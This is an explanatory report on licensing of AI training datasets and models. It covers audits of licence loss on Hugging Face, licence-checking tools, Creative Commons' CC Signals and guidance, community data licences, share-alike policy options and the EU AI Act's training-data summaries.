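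The findings about datasets are much stronger than those about models, because a copy of a corpus contains the texts themselves. Reposting CC BY-SA articles under an MIT licence without the original notice breaches CC BY-SA, whatever courts decide about models. The 122 restricted datasets that appeared on Hugging Face as open to commercial use are therefore good evidence of a problem, though Mahari and colleagues did not check who held rights in each one. The finding that 62.3% of chains had an undeclared licence is also sound as a measure of how often users can't establish the terms, but not as a measure of infringement.

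In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced the sources of 2,852 datasets that appeared to allow commercial use and found that only 605 (21%) were still acceptable for it. They scored each dataset by its riskiest source, direct or indirect. UltraFeedback, which has an MIT label, went from low risk to high risk because its makers used GPT-4 and material from Common Crawl. Under this method, almost any dataset that includes web text will fail, even where an exception would allow a company to train on it. The 21% is better read as the share that meets one company's cautious standard.

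Fine-tuned and merged models are the hardest case because they contain an altered version of the parent model's weights. If copyright protects weights, publishing such a model needs the owner's permission. Whether copyright protects them is unsettled, because software sets their values. The 8.05% rate of replaced licences is therefore more worrying than the much higher rate of missing licences on adapters, which people can publish without the parent's weights. However, Han and colleagues' example of a replaced licence is again a Llama model, and only about 0.5% of the models broke the two rules they wrote for Creative Commons and no-derivatives terms.

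### What a downstream user can check

How much a user needs to check depends on what they plan to do. A company should look for non-commercial terms before copying a corpus, and anyone who republishes one needs to check the licence terms of everything in it.

The most useful step is to find the original publisher's page, rather than the most-downloaded copy, and look for a licence that refers to the data and not just the code. If the page names its sources, those are worth checking too.

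A user can trace a model's listed parent models and training datasets back to the beginning. NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT, one of the models Han and colleagues examined, lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, including one under CC BY-NC 4.0 and another under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. If the publisher lists no training data, the user can't tell what data was used, even if the model is labelled Apache-2.0.

Writing to the makers is worth the trouble. Chen and colleagues received 12 replies to 14 e-mails, an unusually high response rate, although most of the answers were unfavourable to commercial users. It also helps to save a dated copy of the licence page, because a company that relies on a licence may have to show years later that the owner offered it.

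### How well the automatic tools work

Several groups have built software to check licence compliance, and it is better at reading licences than at deciding whether somebody has broken one. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LiAgent, which uses language models to work out what a licence permits, forbids and requires. In tests on 140 licences and altered versions of them, LiAgent scored 87% on F1, a measure that combines how much a tool finds with how often its findings are correct. Two older approaches scored 58% and 76%.

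Wang and colleagues' rules for conflicts are much more debatable. They report a conflict in 52% of the supply chains they studied, but they count MIT software that depends on Apache-2.0 material as a conflict. Programmers routinely combine the two, and can do so lawfully by keeping both sets of notices. When the team reported 60 conflicts to the projects, developers confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Some of the other 49 may also have been real, since half of the licence questions that people raise about models on Hugging Face are still open after two years.

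LicenseRec, the prototype from the 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, suggests a replacement licence when it detects a conflict. The audit reports that it could name at least one licence that satisfied the researchers' rules for 78.0% of conflicts between datasets and models and 86.4% of those between models and applications. Nobody relicensed anything, and a conflict caused by non-commercial data often has no such fix.

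Other tools are meant to fill in missing licence information or keep it from being lost. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) predicts licences that publishers left out, which raised the number of parent and child models available for comparison from 64,669 to 141,669. A prediction may help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use a model. Before a scientific dataset goes online, *SetGo* (2026) checks the licence name against a standard list and copies the terms into the dataset's page and its machine-readable description. This would prevent the first loss in the Wikipedia example, but a CC BY 4.0 label on scraped newspaper articles would still pass the check.

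Tracing sources is the task that most needs automating. Kim and colleagues compared their AI agent with human experts at finding all of a dataset's sources. The experts missed more than 35% of them, and the agent still missed just under 19%. Even one missed source may carry a non-commercial licence. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public database built with the agent, says that lawyers also check the findings and that the company can't guarantee their accuracy.

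## What can licensors do about uses the licence does not reach?

A Creative Commons licence has no effect on uses that copyright law allows without permission, even if the licence label is kept at every step of reuse. In many countries, these uses include at least some AI training. Licensors who want to limit training or get something in return need other means, and Creative Commons has been trying to develop one since 2025.

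### The guidance of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Creative Commons published *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*. It had reviewed whether its advice on choosing a licence, written for human reuse, still made sense, and concluded that it did, without substantial changes. Creative Commons still advises licensors to use the most flexible licence that suits their purpose, and says some purposes call for a stricter one.

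A stricter licence does not stop AI training that a copyright exception already permits, but it does restrict people who rely on the licence. An author who moves from CC BY to CC BY-ND to keep AI companies away may lose a volunteer who would have translated her essay, while the companies train on it as before. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* says that the only way to guarantee that no AI uses a work is not to share it.

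This reasoning is convincing for the ND and SA terms but weaker for NC. If an author has opted out in the EU, a company may still train commercially on her text under CC BY but not under CC BY-NC. The choice of licence therefore matters to authors who opt out and are mainly worried about commercial training in the EU.

Stricter licences also keep works out of some models in practice, but mostly the wrong ones from the licensor's point of view. The Common Pile and the German Commons leave out all NC and ND text to respect licence terms, whereas a company that relies on fair use has no reason to look at the licence.

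Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, complains that Creative Commons' guide for scientific data offers only CC0 and CC BY, with no non-commercial option. Companies may therefore train on the data, although Creative Commons has campaigned against their practices elsewhere. Creative Commons would presumably answer that the licence should stay open and that obligations on AI companies should come from another instrument. That position is consistent, but until the other instrument exists, a researcher who follows the guide gets an open licence without those obligations.

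Researchers in Africa complain that global companies reuse African-language datasets while the communities that made them see little recognition or return, according to Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*. Funders often require CC BY or CC0 for the research they pay for, so data collectors may have no choice of licence. Creative Commons accepts that its licences cannot, by design, prevent this imbalance.

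### From polite requests to a contract

Creative Commons presented the first draft of its other instrument, CC Signals, on 25 June 2025. The draft consisted of four requests that a data holder could attach to a collection. The table paraphrases these requests, and The Conversation's *Creative Commons Signals for AI usage of human content* reproduces their wording.

| Signal | What it asked of the AI developer |
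|---|---|
| Credit | Give credit suited to the way you use the material |
| Direct Contribution | Support the data holder with money or in kind, according to your use and your means |
| Ecosystem Contribution | Support the wider community you benefit from, on the same basis |
| Open | Use the material only in an open AI system |

A data holder could choose Credit alone or Credit with one of the other three signals (Digital Camera World's *AI has broken artists' relationship with the internet*). Credit meant at least citing the training dataset, and chatbots that retrieved a page were expected to link to it (SiliconANGLE's *Creative Commons introduces CC Signals framework for AI data use* (2025)). Under the Open signal, a holder could ask for freely licensed weights only, or also for the tools used to build the model.

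The requests were to be either legally binding or a matter of good manners, depending on whether copyright applied. Creative Commons described the idea as "defining manners for machines". The draft offered no way to refuse AI use altogether. Creative Commons' *Why CC Signals* (2025) said the signals were for people who wanted to keep sharing, but with some terms attached.

Hundreds of people responded, many of them angrily. Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* lists their objections, including that the signals lent legitimacy to AI training, that they contained no opt-out, and that companies which ignore copyright and robots.txt were unlikely to respond to a polite request. Individual artists felt that the tool did not serve them, and Creative Commons agreed that it had designed this phase for holders of large datasets. *Seven Questions about CC Signals*, on the Scholarly Kitchen blog,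 also raised a legal problem, which is that one of the licences already permits reuse for any purpose and the licences are irrevocable. A Direct Contribution signal on a CC BY article would have requested payment for reuse that the author had already allowed for free.

Creative Commons missed its November 2025 target for a test version of CC Signals. In its *Update on CC Signals* of 23 April 2026, it accepted the central criticism that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power".

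Creative Commons also considered writing the missing conditions into the licences themselves, but decided against it. Anyone who sees a Creative Commons licence should be able to rely on its standard text, and the organisation's trademark policy forbids people to call a work CC-licensed if they add restrictions to the licence. Licensors also disagree, perhaps irreconcilably, about controlling uses outside copyright. Some regard any such control as a betrayal of the open movement, and others think it essential.

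The plan that followed in May 2026 had three parts. Credit would become a requirement instead of a preference, starting with chatbots that retrieve identifiable pages. Creative Commons would press for opt-outs that exempt public-interest uses. It would also develop a legal tool that lets libraries, archives and similar bodies set conditions on access to their collections, with more conditions for heavy bulk users and none for public-interest users (Creative Commons). After a workshop in London, it narrowed the work further, to testing the tool first with a small group of data stewards. Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* acknowledges that some participants opposed the overall approach.

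As of December 2026, the tool is a standard contract still in development. A data steward would use it when offering bulk access, for example through a dataset download or an API (an interface through which programs request data). *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, The Conversation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum and Civic News Company took part in a meeting about it in Chicago in November. Creative Commons plans a public test version in early 2027, so licensors cannot use the contract yet.

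Creative Commons has also stopped using "attribution" for everything it wants from AI developers. People generally cannot trace an answer to a particular training text, so Creative Commons has coined the term SourceConnection for making the links between AI systems and their sources more visible (Hollich 2026, in *Keeping the Internet Human*). It is still unclear what a developer would have to do to comply.

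### How far a bulk-access contract could reach

Suppose a museum offers 200,000 transcribed letters through an API, and a company agrees by contract to credit the museum and help pay for its servers. If the company doesn't pay, the museum can sue for breach of contract, even if a court would consider the training fair use. Such a contract is therefore an improvement on the 2025 signals.

Like the download terms for Common Voice, the contract binds only the company that accepted it, so another developer can scrape the same letters from the museum's public pages. The museum's bargaining power therefore comes from offering a clean, complete file that is convenient enough to be worth paying for. Wikimedia Enterprise already sells convenient access to Wikipedia's free content.

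Existing licences also limit the terms the contract can include. If the museum owns the letters or they are under CC0, the museum can set any terms it likes. If the transcribers own the text and licensed it to the museum under CC BY, the museum may not add terms that restrict what CC BY permits. It could still charge for the API, because no licence requires anyone to provide a free one, but a ban on training would probably breach the transcribers' licence. Because the contract is meant to preserve open licences, it will have to distinguish clearly between charging for access and restricting use.

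Courts differ on whether a website can use a contract to restrict the use of material it doesn't own. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a website to restrict by contract the use of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed X's claims against a company that had scraped its public posts, partly because X was trying to create something like a private copyright in its users' posts. An American steward who used a contract to restrict other people's CC BY texts would have to address that argument.

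### Other routes, and what makes them binding

| Route | What makes it binding | Who can avoid it | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable opt-out | EU copyright law; little elsewhere | Research organisations; companies outside its reach; anyone relying on a CC BY licence | May turn away archives as well as AI companies |
| Gated download | The contract the user accepts | People who get a copy from someone else | No anonymous access; often no mirrors |
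| Paid crawling | A technical barrier | Crawlers that disguise themselves | Researchers and archives may have to pay too |
| Community licence | Copyright, plus a contract if access is gated | Users whom a copyright exception covers | Open corpora have to leave the material out |

An opt-out is the easiest option for the owner because it leaves the licence unchanged, but most current opt-out signals are crude. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets basic internet standards, is working on a vocabulary for AI preferences, and Creative Commons has proposed additions so that opting out of commercial AI would not also stop preservation and non-profit research.

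Some owners might prefer to enforce an opt-out with a login or other access control. But Szkalej and Senftleben point out that Creative Commons licensors agree not to object when people bypass technical locks to exercise the licensed rights. An owner who locked CC BY-SA text to keep out miners might therefore have given up the legal protection for that lock.

Websites can charge crawlers for access even to public domain text, because the charge doesn't depend on copyright. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system that withholds a page from a crawler unless its operator pays a set price. It is easier to charge crawlers that identify themselves than those that pose as ordinary browsers. If the page is under CC BY, the licence lets an operator that has paid once share the text with anyone for free. Creative Commons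 gave such systems cautious support in December 2025.

All these barriers also affect people the owner never meant to exclude. Creative Commons gives three examples: news sites that block bots also hinder web archives, X's paid API shut out researchers, and the computing society ACM now recommends CC BY-NC-ND to authors, which hinders collaboration. Restricting access by purpose would do less damage, but someone would have to check each user's purpose, and a small archive may not have the staff.

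### Licences written by language communities

Some communities have written their own licences because they consider open licences unfair to speakers of small languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from volunteers to build speech recognition for the Māori language. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, it looks after the data on behalf of the speakers. Others need its permission to use the data, which depends on whether their project benefits Māori.

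Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), from the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria, users in developing countries may reuse the data on generous terms, while those in richer countries are expected to share the benefits. The Esethu licence, first used for a corpus of isiXhosa speech, also favours African users. Outside companies pay for commercial use, and the income is meant to fund further data collection.

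These licences address the African researchers' complaint much better than CC BY does, but they are still copyright licences, so an American company that already has a copy can still argue fair use. Te Hiku protects its recordings mainly by controlling who gets them. A community that posts its corpus for anonymous download under NOODL or Esethu has much less control, so these licences work best when combined with restricted access and a contract.

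These licences separate a corpus from the rest of the commons. The Common Pile could not include a corpus with different terms for Africans and Europeans, because it would not count as openly licensed. A lab also couldn't translate an Esethu-licensed text, blend it with Wikipedia and publish the result, because CC BY-SA would forbid the extra conditions. It could train on both in-house if each licence allowed it. Terms that depend on location are also hard to apply in some cases, such as a Kenyan start-up with an American owner. A team whose funder requires CC BY can't use these licences unless the funder makes an exception.

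That separation may be an acceptable drawback for a speech community whose main worry is outside companies, but it is much harder to justify for a corpus whose makers mostly want other people to use the language.

### Should exceptions prevail over share-alike?

Share-alike terms probably don't apply to most models trained on the work of Wikipedia's editors, so the editors face a related choice. Szkalej and Senftleben describe two policies for the Creative Commons community.

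Under one policy, copyright exceptions continue to override the licences. Developers in the EU may then train on CC BY-SA text without accepting a share-alike duty, and a company can build a closed model from Wikipedia. The case for this policy is that a licence meant to widen access should not take away freedoms that the law gives everyone. The policy also treats start-ups, libraries and volunteers alike, and it needs no new licence. It fits Creative Commons' view that the commons is under threat "but expanding copyright is not the solution" (Creative Commons).

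Under the other approach, licensors reserve their rights so that the EU's general mining exception no longer applies, and then offer permission to train on conditions. A developer who accepts must release the model on share-alike terms, make chatbot users accept such terms before they get an answer, or both. These duties would come from a contract, so they would apply whether or not the model had memorised anything. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that the duty should arise when somebody trains on the work or when traces of it reappear in an output, instead of depending on Adapted Material.

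The argument for reserving rights is that share-alike has always been a bargain, and AI companies currently benefit from it without sharing in return. The publishing scholar Martin Paul Eve, quoted by Library Learning Space (2025), argues similarly that share-alike in academic publishing would stop large publishers from putting adapted open work into closed volumes. Legal uncertainty also strengthens the argument, because a developer that sells a model worldwide might accept conditions in exchange for clear permission.

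But the policy would reach fewer developers than it seems to. Licensors cannot opt out of fair use, and research organisations in the EU could go on mining regardless. Szkalej and Senftleben concede that if an output contains nothing protected, it is unclear how the duty could bind people who receive that output from the chatbot's user.

For text already under CC BY-SA 4.0, a reservation alone would achieve very little, because a company could still train under the licence. The stronger terms would need a new licence, and a developer could avoid them by training on an old copy of Wikipedia. Different share-alike terms could also conflict, even for a developer who wanted to release everything. The first policy is therefore the realistic one for existing corpora. The second is worth trying for new collections, preferably under a single standard licence.

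### What the EU's training summaries reveal

Whichever terms licensors choose, they can enforce them only if they know who used their work. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including openly released ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template that sets the level of detail. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

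| Source of the training data | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of all the public data used of that type, such as text; a general description of the rest |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped; for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | Whether it has such agreements, and for what types of data |

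Because of the 3% threshold, companies don't have to name most of the corpora that licensors care about. A company that trains on 15 trillion tokens of public text datasets has to name only those with more than 450 billion. The filtered Common Pile, at about 460 billion, would just qualify, but Danish Dynaword, at 4.8 billion, would not. For a speech model trained on a million hours of public recordings, the threshold is 30,000 hours. The company would have to name VoxPopuli if it used all 400,000 hours, but not LibriSpeech, which has 1,000.

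A small corpus may still turn up inside a larger one. If a company names a public web corpus as a training source, a newspaper can download that corpus and search it for its own articles. Finding them shows that they were in the source, though the company may have filtered them out before training.

The list of domains is more useful to website owners. A newspaper with a large archive has a fair chance of appearing in it, but a personal blog has very little chance. An entry shows that the company scraped the site but not which pages it kept, so a Wikipedia editor who finds wikipedia.org in the list can't tell whether the company kept a particular article. A blogger who finds no entry can't conclude that the company left the blog out.

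The summary can seldom prove that a company trained on a particular corpus, but it can supply part of the proof. A licensor whose dataset a company has named would start from a similar position to GEMA, because OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. Other licensors can ask the company directly. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise a contact point for rights holders' complaints, but this doesn't oblige them to disclose a full list of their data.
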